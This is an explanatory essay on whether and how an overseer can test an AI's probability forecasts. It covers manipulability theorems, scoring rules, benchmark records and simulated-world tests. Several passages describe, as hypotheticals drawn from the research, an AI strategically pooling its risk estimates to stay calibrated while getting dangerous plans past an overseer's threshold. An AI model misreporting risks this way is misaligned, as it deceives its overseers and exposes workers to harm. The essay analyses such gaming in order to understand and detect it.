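In 2003, the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that replacing calibration with a cleverer test doesn't help if the test meets two reasonable conditions. The tester must reach a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities must pass with high probability, say 95%, whatever process generates the outcomes. For any such test, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the process can pass with practically the same probability, whatever the outcomes.

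The reason is easiest to see when the test uses a single outcome. Someone who says there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow might be right. A tester who failed them whenever it rained would fail an honest expert 30% of the time, so the tester has to pass almost everyone. For longer records, Sandroni's proof uses the same kind of game as Hart's. In that game, Nature gains nothing by choosing a process at random, because a random choice among processes is itself a process, and a forecaster who knew the odds could report it.

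Sandroni's theorem covers tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Eran Shmaya showed in 2008 that the result for such tests still holds when the tester has no deadline for a verdict. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, let the tester examine the forecaster's entire theory, including what it would have predicted in other circumstances. Even then, an ignorant forecaster can choose in advance a number of periods, however large, and will probably avoid rejection for that long.

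Keeping the test secret helps little if the forecaster knows the odds with which the tester picks among several tests, because, as Foster and Vohra note, the mixture then counts as one more known test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing every possible test at once, so secrecy does help when the forecaster cannot guess the odds. An AI that has read everything published about how people evaluate forecasters might guess them fairly well.

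### An informed forecaster with its own aims

An AI that knows a lot about ports doesn't need these tricks. It can pass a calibration test by reporting what it believes, but other ways of passing may suit it better. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) studied how much an informed forecaster can gain by choosing among them.

In their example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, so the truthful forecast of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. They compare truthful forecasts with vaguer and bolder ones over ten days, and allow an average calibration error of 0.1. The table adds the Brier scores.

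| Forecasts used | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Calibration test | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (truthful) | 4 of 5 days | 1 of 5 days | Pass | 0.16 |
| 60% and 40% (coarse) | 3 of 5 days | 2 of 5 days | Pass | 0.24 |
| 100% and 0% (extreme) | 4 of 5 days | 1 of 5 days | Fail | 0.20 |

The coarse forecaster passes the test by giving the same forecast on days with different chances of rain. In the long run, it says "60%" on two-thirds of the days when the true chance is 80% and on one-third of the days when it is 20%. The average chance of rain on the days it says "60%" is exactly 60%. The extreme forecaster fails, even though its forecasts are more accurate than the coarse forecaster's by the Brier score.

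Jain and Perchet proved that a forecaster can depart from the truth and still pass the calibration test only by mixing forecasts in this way, at least when the statistics of the process don't drift over time. The forecasts that pass in the long run are the "mean-preserving contractions" of the truthful ones. A forecaster makes one by merging some of its truthful forecasts and announcing their weighted average, which moves the forecasts closer together but keeps the overall average the same. It can't move them further apart and still pass. For example, if the true chance of rain is never above 80%, a forecaster that keeps announcing 100% will fail, because it won't rain on all of those days.

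An AI that wants its plans approved can pass a calibration test while misreporting its belief about every plan. Suppose it proposes 100 plans, 50 with a 2% risk of serious job losses and 50 with an 18% risk, and the overseer blocks any plan with a reported risk above 12%. If the AI reports truthfully, the overseer approves 50 plans, and about one causes serious job losses. If it reports 10% for every plan, the overseer approves all 100, and about ten cause them. The AI is then perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the plans it rated at 10% led to serious job losses.

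A stricter overseer might block anything above 8%. The AI can then report 8% for all 50 safe plans and 30 of the dangerous ones and stay calibrated, because (50 × 2% + 30 × 18%)/80 = 8%. It truthfully reports 18% for the remaining 20, which the overseer blocks. An AI that could not tell the plans apart would have to report 10% for all of them, and the overseer would block them all. As Jain and Perchet put it, information is valuable to the forecaster because it can gain more from strategic forecasting. A better-informed AI is therefore more useful to an honest overseer and better at getting dangerous plans past a calibration test.

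Their model assumes that the decision-maker takes forecasts at face value while the forecaster keeps passing, and that failing carries a heavy penalty for the forecaster. A decision-maker could instead ignore the stated numbers and learn from experience what each forecast means. Jain and Perchet show that this can be worse. In one of their games, the forecaster says "low" when the chance is 20% and "high" when it is 80% for the first half of the record, then swaps the two words. The decision-maker adapts slowly because it has so much experience of the old meanings, and the forecaster's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5.

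### What a scoring rule adds

A proper scoring rule penalises the AI that reports 10% for everything. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.0900, whereas truthful forecasts of 2% and 18% would score 0.0836. That is only 7% lower, although the truthful forecasts would have prevented about nine harms out of ten. Under the logarithmic rule, the truthful score is about 12% lower. The difference comes from the refinement part of the score, which a calibration test does not measure.

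The overseer sees only the score of 0.0900. This could come from an AI that hides what it knows or from one that cannot tell the plans apart, and it might also be the best score anyone could achieve. Foster and Vohra point out that the best attainable score depends on how unpredictable the process is, which the tester does not know. They conclude that scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot establish that either is right.

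Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that someone who knows nothing about the subject can turn any forecaster's forecasts into new ones whose Brier score is better by nearly all of the original calibration error. If an AI says 5% and harm follows 10% of the time, the overseer can learn to read "5%" as 10%. But if the AI says 10% for every plan, its forecasts don't help the overseer tell riskier plans from safer ones.

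The overseer can detect that a uniform 10% forecast is wrong if they can sort the plans independently. Suppose that 40 of the 50 dangerous plans involve small ports, but only 10 of the safe ones do. Harm then follows 14.8% of the plans at small ports and 5.2% of the others, so 10% is visibly wrong for both groups. To be calibrated within each group, the AI would have to give forecasts that reflect at least what port size reveals about the risk, and an overseer with a 12% limit would start blocking plans at small ports. This only works for features that the overseer can observe and thinks to check.

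### Asking about histories that did not happen

There are tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) found in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that such tests must use predictions about what would follow data that nobody has yet observed. A forecaster who each day reports only the probability for tomorrow never makes such predictions.

Pomatto gives a simple version with swans. The forecaster hands over a complete theory, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of white and black swans. Under any theory, the chance that the first *n* swans are white and a later one is black falls towards zero as *n* grows. The tester finds an *n* for which the theory puts this chance below 5%, and rejects the theory if it happens. An honest expert therefore has less than a 5% chance of rejection. An ignorant forecaster might pick at random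 from a list of prepared theories. But each theory has its own *n*, and a run of white swans as long as the largest *n*, followed by a black one, refutes every theory on the list.

This guarantees only that the ignorant forecaster fails on some sequences. Those sequences may be very unlikely, and they may take longer to appear than the overseer can wait. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, constructed a more powerful test of this kind, but they say they do not claim that an uninformed expert is likely to fail it, and they stop short of recommending it.

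It still seems useful to ask an AI for a whole theory. The overseer can ask thousands of questions, such as what the AI would forecast if freight fell by half in March, or if it fell and then recovered, and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Most of the answers can never be tested against outcomes, though.

### Comparing forecasters

Comparing forecasters can reveal errors that testing one alone would miss. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed a "cross-calibration" test, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Suppose one AI gives every plan a 10% chance of harm, while another correctly gives some plans 2% and the rest 18%. Among the plans to which the second AI gives 18%, harm follows 18% of the time, so the first AI fails and the second passes. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities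 is guaranteed to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. Forecasters who don't know them fail except on a set of processes that is "small" in a topological sense. Such a set may still be probable, and Olszewski and Sandroni show that results of this type can look almost the opposite when one measures size by probability.

In 2008, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a different test, which compares two forecasters by which one gave the higher probability to what happened. If one forecaster knows the true process, then either the test identifies that forecaster or the other's predictions were also close to the truth. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, turn the ratio of the two probabilities into a score between 0 and 1. A forecaster who gave the actual outcomes 20 times the probability that the other did scores 20/21, or about 95%. They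 show that this method gives the right verdict within a fixed, finite time when the forecasts are different enough.

For the 2%/18% plans, that time is fairly short. Each outcome adds about 0.04 on average to the natural logarithm of the ratio in the truthful AI's favour, so the ratio typically reaches 20 to 1 after about 75 plans. But a high ranking shows only that one forecaster is better than the other. If the true chance of rain is 50%, Kavaler and Smorodinsky's method will rank someone who always says 60% above someone who always says 10%.

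Comparing forecasters works best when at least one is informed and honest. Foster and Vohra cite a result that if no forecaster knows the truth, several ignorant ones can each pass a test meant to pick out an informed one. They also note that a forecaster who knows its rival's method is again facing a known test. Two copies of the same AI are a poor choice for this reason, and because they might hide the same things.

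These methods also need an outcome for every plan, and a plan that the overseer blocks never produces one. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and an adviser who each want an observer to judge them the better informed. The observer sees only the outcome of the chosen option. If the two choose at the same time, some scoring method identifies the better-informed one in the long run. If one responds to the other, no scoring method can do this in general. In the special case of accepting or rejecting a risky project, a scoring method can work if the adviser speaks first, but not if the decision-maker does.

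In Babichenko's model with two options, no scoring method can both identify the better-informed party and secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions. Choosing by coin toss already secures half. A decision-maker who cares only about looking better than the adviser will sometimes choose the option that serves this aim, even when the other would do more good. Real decision-makers usually care about the results as well, so they might lose less of the benefit in practice.

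### Narrowing what the forecaster may claim

Sandroni's theorem requires a test that an honest expert can pass whatever the true process is. An overseer that already knows something about the process can drop this requirement. Suppose one of two theories must be true, and the data will almost certainly show which one. An ignorant forecaster has to guess, and cannot guarantee much better than a 50% chance of passing.

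Olszewski and Sandroni show that the shape of the permitted set matters more than its size. If every mixture of two permitted theories is also permitted, and the set includes its boundary, an ignorant forecaster can still pass. This is true even if the overseer knows that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter. But the overseer can catch the ignorant forecaster by excluding only theories whose forecasts stay close to 50% too often. A forecaster then passes by submitting a permitted theory that gave the observed outcomes many times the probability that coin-tossing would have.

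An overseer could use the historical frequency instead of the coin as the baseline, and accept an AI's forecasts of unemployment only if they clearly beat it. This rule is sensible, but economies may be so unpredictable that the historical frequency is the best possible forecast two years ahead. In that case an honest AI will report that frequency and fail, and an AI could pass only by sounding more certain than it is.

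*Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) presents a calibration test with a similar but less obvious drawback. An ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate the test, but an informed forecaster may fail it for some true processes. The set of those processes is again topologically small, but this does not assure an overseer that the economy is outside it.

Another solution is to limit the forecaster's computing power. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) designed a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving very hard computational problems. In one version, the sequence of outcomes encodes a large number followed by its factors. The tester can check the factors by multiplying them, but a forecaster who doesn't know what is coming would have to factor the number. Foster and Vohra conclude from this that people should be sceptical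 when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

An overseer facing an advanced AI is in that situation. But the protection depends on sequences specially constructed to contain factoring problems, and unemployment figures don't contain them. It also doesn't help with calibration tests, because a forecaster can pass Pomatto's two-forecast version with simple arithmetic.

### Contracts that an ignorant forecaster would refuse

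An overseer might try to discourage ignorant forecasters from coming forward, instead of testing everyone who does. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni consider an expert who receives a payment for its forecasts and pays a larger penalty if it fails a test. If the test is calibration, an ignorant expert can safely accept the offer, because it knows how to pass. If nobody can manipulate the test, an ignorant expert who judges the offer by its worst case will refuse, though a more optimistic one may still accept.

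In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) instead consider an expert who may know no more than a charlatan at first but can find out more, for instance by running a pilot study. They prove that if experts cannot learn, every charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept. If experts can learn enough at a limited cost, a simple contract can separate some of them from charlatans. Under this contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome happens.

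Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and one of them has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. A pilot study costs 5 and points to the likelier outcome 75% of the time. A forecaster is paid 45 but must pay a penalty of 100 if the outcome they name occurs. A charlatan who thinks the outcomes equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time, and so to lose 5. An expert with the same belief runs the study and names the outcome it points away from. This lowers the risk of the penalty to 37.5%, so the expert expects to gain 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5.

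A charlatan who is wrongly convinced that one outcome has only a 30% chance will expect to gain 15 and accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if every expert would accept a contract, some charlatans would too. The contract therefore discourages forecasters who know they are ignorant, but not those who are overconfident.

It is also unclear what would count as a payment or a penalty for an AI. The overseer could fine the company that runs the AI or restrict the AI's future permissions, but the contract works only if the forecaster cares more about these penalties than about getting the present plan approved. A grocery chain that expects to save millions by moving its imports would accept a small fine to get its plan approved.

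### Short records

Most of these theorems describe what happens as a record grows without limit, but an overseer of port moves may have only a few dozen outcomes. Hart proved that *N*³ forecasts are enough for an ignorant forecaster to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/*N*. That means 1,000 forecasts for an error of ten percentage points and 8,000 for five. Hart's sharper estimate lowers the 1,000 to about 760. These figures allow for a rainmaker who is trying to make the forecaster look bad. Economic outcomes are seldom chosen that way, so an ignorant AI could often pass the test on a much shorter record by quoting the historical frequency.

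A short record also makes it hard for honest forecasters to pass. Jain and Perchet note that after one day, a truthful forecast of 80% fails their test whether or not it rains. Suppose an AI knows every probability exactly and makes 50 forecasts, five each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Chance alone will produce an average calibration error of about 14 or 15 points. An overseer who wants honest forecasters to pass has to allow at least that much error, and will then pass many dishonest ones.

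Short records can even favour an AI that hides what it knows. Suppose an overseer sees the outcomes of 50 plans, half with a 2% risk and half with an 18% risk. An AI that reports these risks truthfully will have an average calibration error of about four percentage points, because the overseer has only 25 outcomes to check each forecast against. An AI that says 10% every time will have an error of about three points, because all 50 outcomes count towards the same forecast. An overseer who chose between them by calibration would tend to choose the one that concealed the risk.

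## The public record of AI forecasters, 2024 to 2026

No grocery chain switches ports often enough to give its AI a long record, but AI systems have publicly answered thousands of other forecasting questions. An overseer could start looking for evidence of skill in ForecastBench and FutureEval, two contests against expert humans, and in a few studies that compare AI systems with professional economists.

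### ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Each round of ForecastBench, which the institute runs, has 500 questions. A program generates half of them, the "dataset" questions, from public data such as share prices and the American economic statistics in the FRED database. The other half, the "market" questions, come from platforms where people bet on events or forecast them, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, so no model can have learned the answers in training, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out.

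The human record is much smaller than the AI one. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered a single set of questions in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of the market questions in that set had outcomes. Those 57 count for half of the superforecasters' overall score, as much as their 521 dataset questions.

AI systems submitted in 2026 answered different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions, the scoring code takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts that of the market price on the day forecasts were due (Dominus, *The Copier Line*, 2026). A negative average means the forecaster beat the market. Suppose the market gives an event 80% and a forecaster gives it 90%. If the event happens, the forecaster scores 0.01 and the market 0.04, for an adjusted score of −0.03. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.81 and 0.64, for an adjusted score of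 +0.17.

The superforecasters' median forecast averaged −0.0173. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, averaged −0.0220, and at the end of June 2026 it became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. Language models have an advantage on dataset questions, which mostly reward looking up figures and historical frequencies. Seventeen AI entries already ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions.

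The word "indistinguishable" refers to a statistical test on the overall scores. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the observed one 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. The tests found no statistically significant difference, but they do not show that accuracy is equal, because with 57 human market questions they could easily miss a moderate difference. The institute says that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and that they may change as more questions resolve.

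### The dispute over parity

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that AI systems kept improving for two years while the human scores did not change. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, though they normally do discuss and update them. The institute had itself warned that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It seems to have published no results from that round by early December.

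The newest superforecaster results come from the November 2026 elections and don't include AI. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covers forecasts made the day before the vote for 16 races. Alaska was still too close to call. If the Democrat won there, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101. If the Republican won, it was 0.108 against 0.130. But a national swing affects all the races, so they amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. The superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and the party's good results nationally favored all three forecasts.

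A reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute objected that the comparison favours humans because it compares one AI system with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any particular member's. The objection matters less now that the leading AI systems also combine several models' forecasts, as Cassi's does.

A harder objection is that a forecaster could do well by repeating the market price and learning nothing else about the event. Every market question comes with the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

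Dominus measured how much seeing the market price helps forecasters. ForecastBench scores forecasts on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 if they had submitted the price they saw. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. This comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because it uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the one they saw. Even so, about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than the older price.

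The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some used them. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still add information that the price doesn't reflect. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that had already matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2025. On 1,610 harder questions from a busy prediction market, the system did slightly worse than the market price, but a combination of the two did better than the price alone.

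This dispute matters a great deal for the port because nobody runs a prediction market on unemployment there. The baseline models' 51.5 is probably too pessimistic a guide, because those models lack the search tools and elaborate programs of the best entries. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the best entries, so an overseer can't tell how much of their skill they would keep without a market price.

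With so many entries, some will also look good by luck. Dominus counts 90 forecasters whose true advantage over the market might be zero. Chance alone would make about two of them appear to beat it, and two do, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Dominus treats both as special cases because other people had named them before the analysis. That is a good defence of the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but a weaker one of Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had scored well, probably on many of the same questions. After a correction for 527 tests, no forecaster demonstrably beats the market.

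Comparing leaderboard scores from different dates can also mislead. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters stood at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, and their adjusted score had not changed. Their index fell because the pool now contained questions that were harder for the market, which lowers everybody's index. Comparing August's AI score with April's human score would wrongly suggest that the humans were still ahead, so an overseer should compare only figures from the same day.

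### Professionals against bots

FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, is better protected against lucky entries and copying. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on questions that the professionals do not answer, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against ten professional forecasters in each season. When an event happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. The third column converts this score into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome than the professionals did.

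| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for what happened | Significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

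The professionals' lead over the bots in summer 2026 was 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large in more than nine seasons out of ten. But the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so either side could still have had an advantage roughly half as large as the professionals' advantage in 2024.

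The result also depends heavily on which AI systems the overseer is considering. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as far behind the professionals as the top ten bots were in 2024. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot, and six of the ten best individual forecasters were human, down from nine in the spring.

AI systems have also entered open tournaments, and in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to the best humans, a year after writing that they could not compete. De Neufville likens tournament places to exhibition results and attributes the AI systems' success mostly to effort. One system read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents, and an AI can do in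 half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week. This should help with forecasts about a port if someone has written down the relevant facts, but less if only a warehouse owner knows them.

It is unclear whether AI systems, having caught up with human forecasters, will surpass them or have reached a limit that applies to both. Alexander's July 2026 post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, quotes a prediction by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is irreducible. Alexander expects the next year or two to settle this. A plateau in AI scores would give overseers some evidence of a limit on how accurately such questions can be forecast. If the scores keep rising, people will soon be relying on forecasts that the best humans could not have made.

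### Inflation, growth and recessions

An AI that correctly "forecasts" inflation in 2019 may be remembering it. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking only about figures that no agency had published yet. Between December 2025 and May 2026, four AI systems with web search estimated sixteen American economic indicators every hour until each official release. As a check, the researchers let an AI continue for five days after a release, and its estimates jumped to the official figure.

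They scored each estimate by how well it would have predicted the stock market's reaction to the release. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 matches the median estimate of the economists in a Bloomberg survey. The best system, GPT-5, scored 0.004, essentially the same as the economists' median. The other three scored below zero. As a group, the AI systems did better than the economists on production and housing and worse on consumer spending and inflation. On employment and unemployment, all four scored close to zero. The four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

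The system's design made some difference. In a later test with one of the same models, a single AI scored −0.080, while a team in which one copy researched and another verified scored +0.020. The single AI departed further from the economists' estimates than the team did, and it picked the right direction only 38% of the time, compared with 54% for the team.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated bets on three indicators. On unemployment, the best AI finished ahead of the Chicago Fed's model. The number of bets makes this evidence look stronger than it is. In one case, GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets on economic growth, but a single published figure decided all of them.

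These estimates are "nowcasts", meaning they concern a period that is over or nearly over. When an AI estimates March inflation in early April, shops have already charged March's prices. An AI can be very good at this by finding relevant information quickly, even if it can't predict prices two years ahead.

To test longer forecasts without waiting, researchers have to use past data and check whether the model remembers it. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) checks whether a model's forecasts of growth and inflation change when the prompt contains a false date. If a model reasons only from the economic figures in the prompt, the date should make little difference. The three tested models' forecasts did shift on some dates, including some when the economy had changed sharply. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's training data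 ends, to see whether their performance diverges. It also builds a portfolio entirely from the AI's memory of past currency returns, as a benchmark for separating memory from forecasting.

Conventional statistical models are easier to test, because the researcher decides what data they learn from. *LGB+* (2026) compares several kinds of machine-learning model with the Survey of Professional Forecasters on inflation, growth, unemployment and other American figures up to early 2025. It trains the models only on earlier data and refits them every two years. It concludes that professionals have an advantage when a policy shift changes how the economy behaves, because they can use judgment and current information. This fits Lucas's warning that old patterns may not hold after policy changes, and suggests that an AI built only on past statistics would struggle most with a permanent change like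 the port move.

There is less evidence on recessions. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) fits a statistical classifier to data from 1947 to 2021 and applies it to 2022–2025, so it could not have learned the later outcomes. The classifier gives a recession probability of essentially zero for all four years, but there was no recession in that period, so a classifier that never predicted one would have done just as well. The study does not compare an AI's recession forecasts with those of economists.

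The Financial Times tested an AI on a related task, forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper used past decisions from November 2024 onwards and controlled for what the AI could have learned in training. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. In September 2025 they kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s, and they were right. But one success at 100% is weak evidence of forecasting skill, and under a logarithmic scoring rule a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

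### From tournament questions to the port

Most of these questions resolve within weeks or months. The chain's AI is forecasting two years ahead, and the company will probably have replaced the model by the time the outcome is known. The new model may well be better, but it won't have a track record on two-year forecasts either.

For distant questions, forecasters can only compare their answers with each other. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of common colds would halve in the United States by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement suggests that none of them made an obvious blunder, but all three may rely on the same historical frequencies and make the same mistake. Alexander notes that there is less data on how AI forecasters handle long-term changes to a whole society.

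Tournament organisers also choose questions that anyone can settle by looking up the outcome. In two years, the overseer will be able to look up the unemployment rate around the old port, but not how much of it the chain caused. The AI's claim is also conditional on the move, and AI systems have had more trouble with conditional questions than with ordinary ones.

In most tournament questions, the forecaster can't influence the event and has nothing to gain except a good score. The chain's AI would cause the event it is forecasting and has an incentive to get its plan approved, so a good tournament record is weak evidence that it will honestly report its beliefs about the port.

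An honest forecaster's skill can still vary from one field to another. Alur and colleagues note that superforecasters in one domain are not necessarily good in others, and criticize ForecastBench for including questions on chess players' ratings, which have little economic relevance. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI that relies on crowd forecasts could inherit those biases.

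Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year, and AI did so within months. Even a good forecaster will sometimes see a 5% event happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to put down to chance. Some experts still doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI progress. One reason for caution is that many of these questions are linked, so a single unexpected jump in AI ability can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

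This weakness could affect the port forecast, because the number of jobs available to laid-off dockers depends partly on how soon other firms begin using AI to run cranes, trucks and warehouses. A forecaster who is excellent at predicting interest rates and elections could still misjudge the pace of adoption and get the port forecast wrong.

An overseer could get more relevant evidence by asking the AI to make forecasts for regions where other companies are about to leave a port. The AI would not cause those departures or gain from a particular answer. It could forecast layoffs after three months, warehouse rents after six and unemployment after two years, and the early results would give some idea of whether it understands port economies. The overseer would probably learn more from a few dozen such cases than from another thousand questions about sport and share prices.

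### Three hundred actions without harm

An overseer might prefer to judge the AI by its conduct instead of its forecasts. Suppose it has taken 300 comparable actions and none caused serious harm. If each action independently carries a risk *r* of serious harm, the chance of this record is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, or about 4.9% when *r* is 1%. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the risk per action is below about 1%.

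For perfect records of about 30 actions or more, this limit is approximately three divided by the number of actions. That approximation is too high for shorter records, so the table uses the full calculation.

| Harmless actions in a row | Highest harm rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To support the AI's figure of 5% for the port in this way, the chain would need 59 comparable moves without a serious rise in unemployment. Fourteen would be enough to reject a risk of 20%, but even if the AI's 5% is correct, the chain has only a 49% chance of making 14 moves without such a rise.

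A serious-harm rate just under 1% may be acceptable for one more action, but not for a large programme. If the overseer lets the AI take another 10,000 actions of the same kind, almost 100 could cause serious harm, even though the earlier 300 were harmless.

The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent. Suppose the 300 actions are freight contracts, 30 in each of ten port regions, and the contracts in a region either all cause harm or are all harmless. The overseer then has only ten independent observations, and a harm rate of up to 26% remains plausible. Delayed harm also reduces the number of useful observations. If harm takes two years to appear and the AI spread its 300 actions evenly over three years, only the first 100 have had time to show harm, so a harm rate of up to 3% remains plausible.

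An overseer may have other reasons to believe the risk is low. If human managers have made thousands of similar moves and one in a thousand caused serious harm, that rate is a sensible starting point, as long as the AI acts much as they did. It is less useful if the AI makes larger moves or acts in many places at once.

The 1% limit is also an average over the actions taken. Suppose 297 of the 300 were completely safe and the other three each had a 50% chance of causing serious harm. All three would turn out harmless one time in eight, leaving the same perfect record. The next action might be another dangerous one, and the overseer would have to rely on the AI's forecast to recognise it.

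## Testing conditional forecasts in simulated worlds

To recognise a dangerous action in advance, an AI has to forecast what the action will change. Nobody can score this forecast against real events, because the chain cannot both move its imports and keep them where they are. If the AI gives a 12% chance of a rise in unemployment with the move and 4% without it, it is claiming that the move raises the chance by eight percentage points, but nobody can observe either probability.

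In a simulated world, an experimenter can come close to observing what happens both with and without the AI's move. They save the world, run it forward 1,000 times with different random numbers, and count how often the event happens. Then they reload the saved world, change only whether the AI makes the move, and run it another 1,000 times. If unemployment rose in 118 runs with the move and 43 without it, the estimated effect would be 7.5 percentage points, give or take about 2.4, which is consistent with the AI's claim of eight.

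In the November 2026 version of ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues used replays of this kind to test 24 language models. They trace the idea to a 2017 proposal by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Under the proposal, forecasters would read reports of computer-played games of *Civilization*, a strategy game about rival empires.

### Scoring against the true probability

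The models read only a text report on the simulated world's state and history up to the moment it was saved, then answer questions about what happens next. The share of replays in which an event happens serves as its true probability.

Knowing an event's true probability removes luck from the score. For most yes-or-no questions, Lee and colleagues score a forecast by the squared gap between it and the true probability, which is the only part of the expected Brier score that depends on the forecaster. A forecast of 20% for an event with a true chance of 5% always gets 0.0225. With real events, the same forecast would get 0.04 if the event didn't happen, which is 95% of the time, and 0.64 if it did.

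The three simulators were a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic simulation. The table shows how many models beat a simple forecast in each. The "base rate" is the average true probability for the same question in the other simulated cities or games. The models did not have it, but a real overseer with good historical records would have something like it.

| World | What the models forecast | Simple forecast | Models that beat it |
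|---|---|---|---|
| City | Events with a 5–95% chance | Base rate | 17 of 24 |
| City | Rarer events | Base rate | 16 of 24 |
| Strategy game | Events with a 5–95% chance | Base rate | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game | Rarer events | Base rate | 9 of 24 |
| Strategy game | Events, given one new fact | Base rate | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic | Infections without vaccination | Epidemic equations | 7 of 24 |
| Epidemic | Infections with vaccination | One that ignores vaccination | 23 of 23 |

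Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings wherever they could control this, so the results probably understate what the models can do. As a check, they ran seven models at the next setting up on 200 questions from the strategy game. Five improved, but all seven still did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%.

### Rare events in a city

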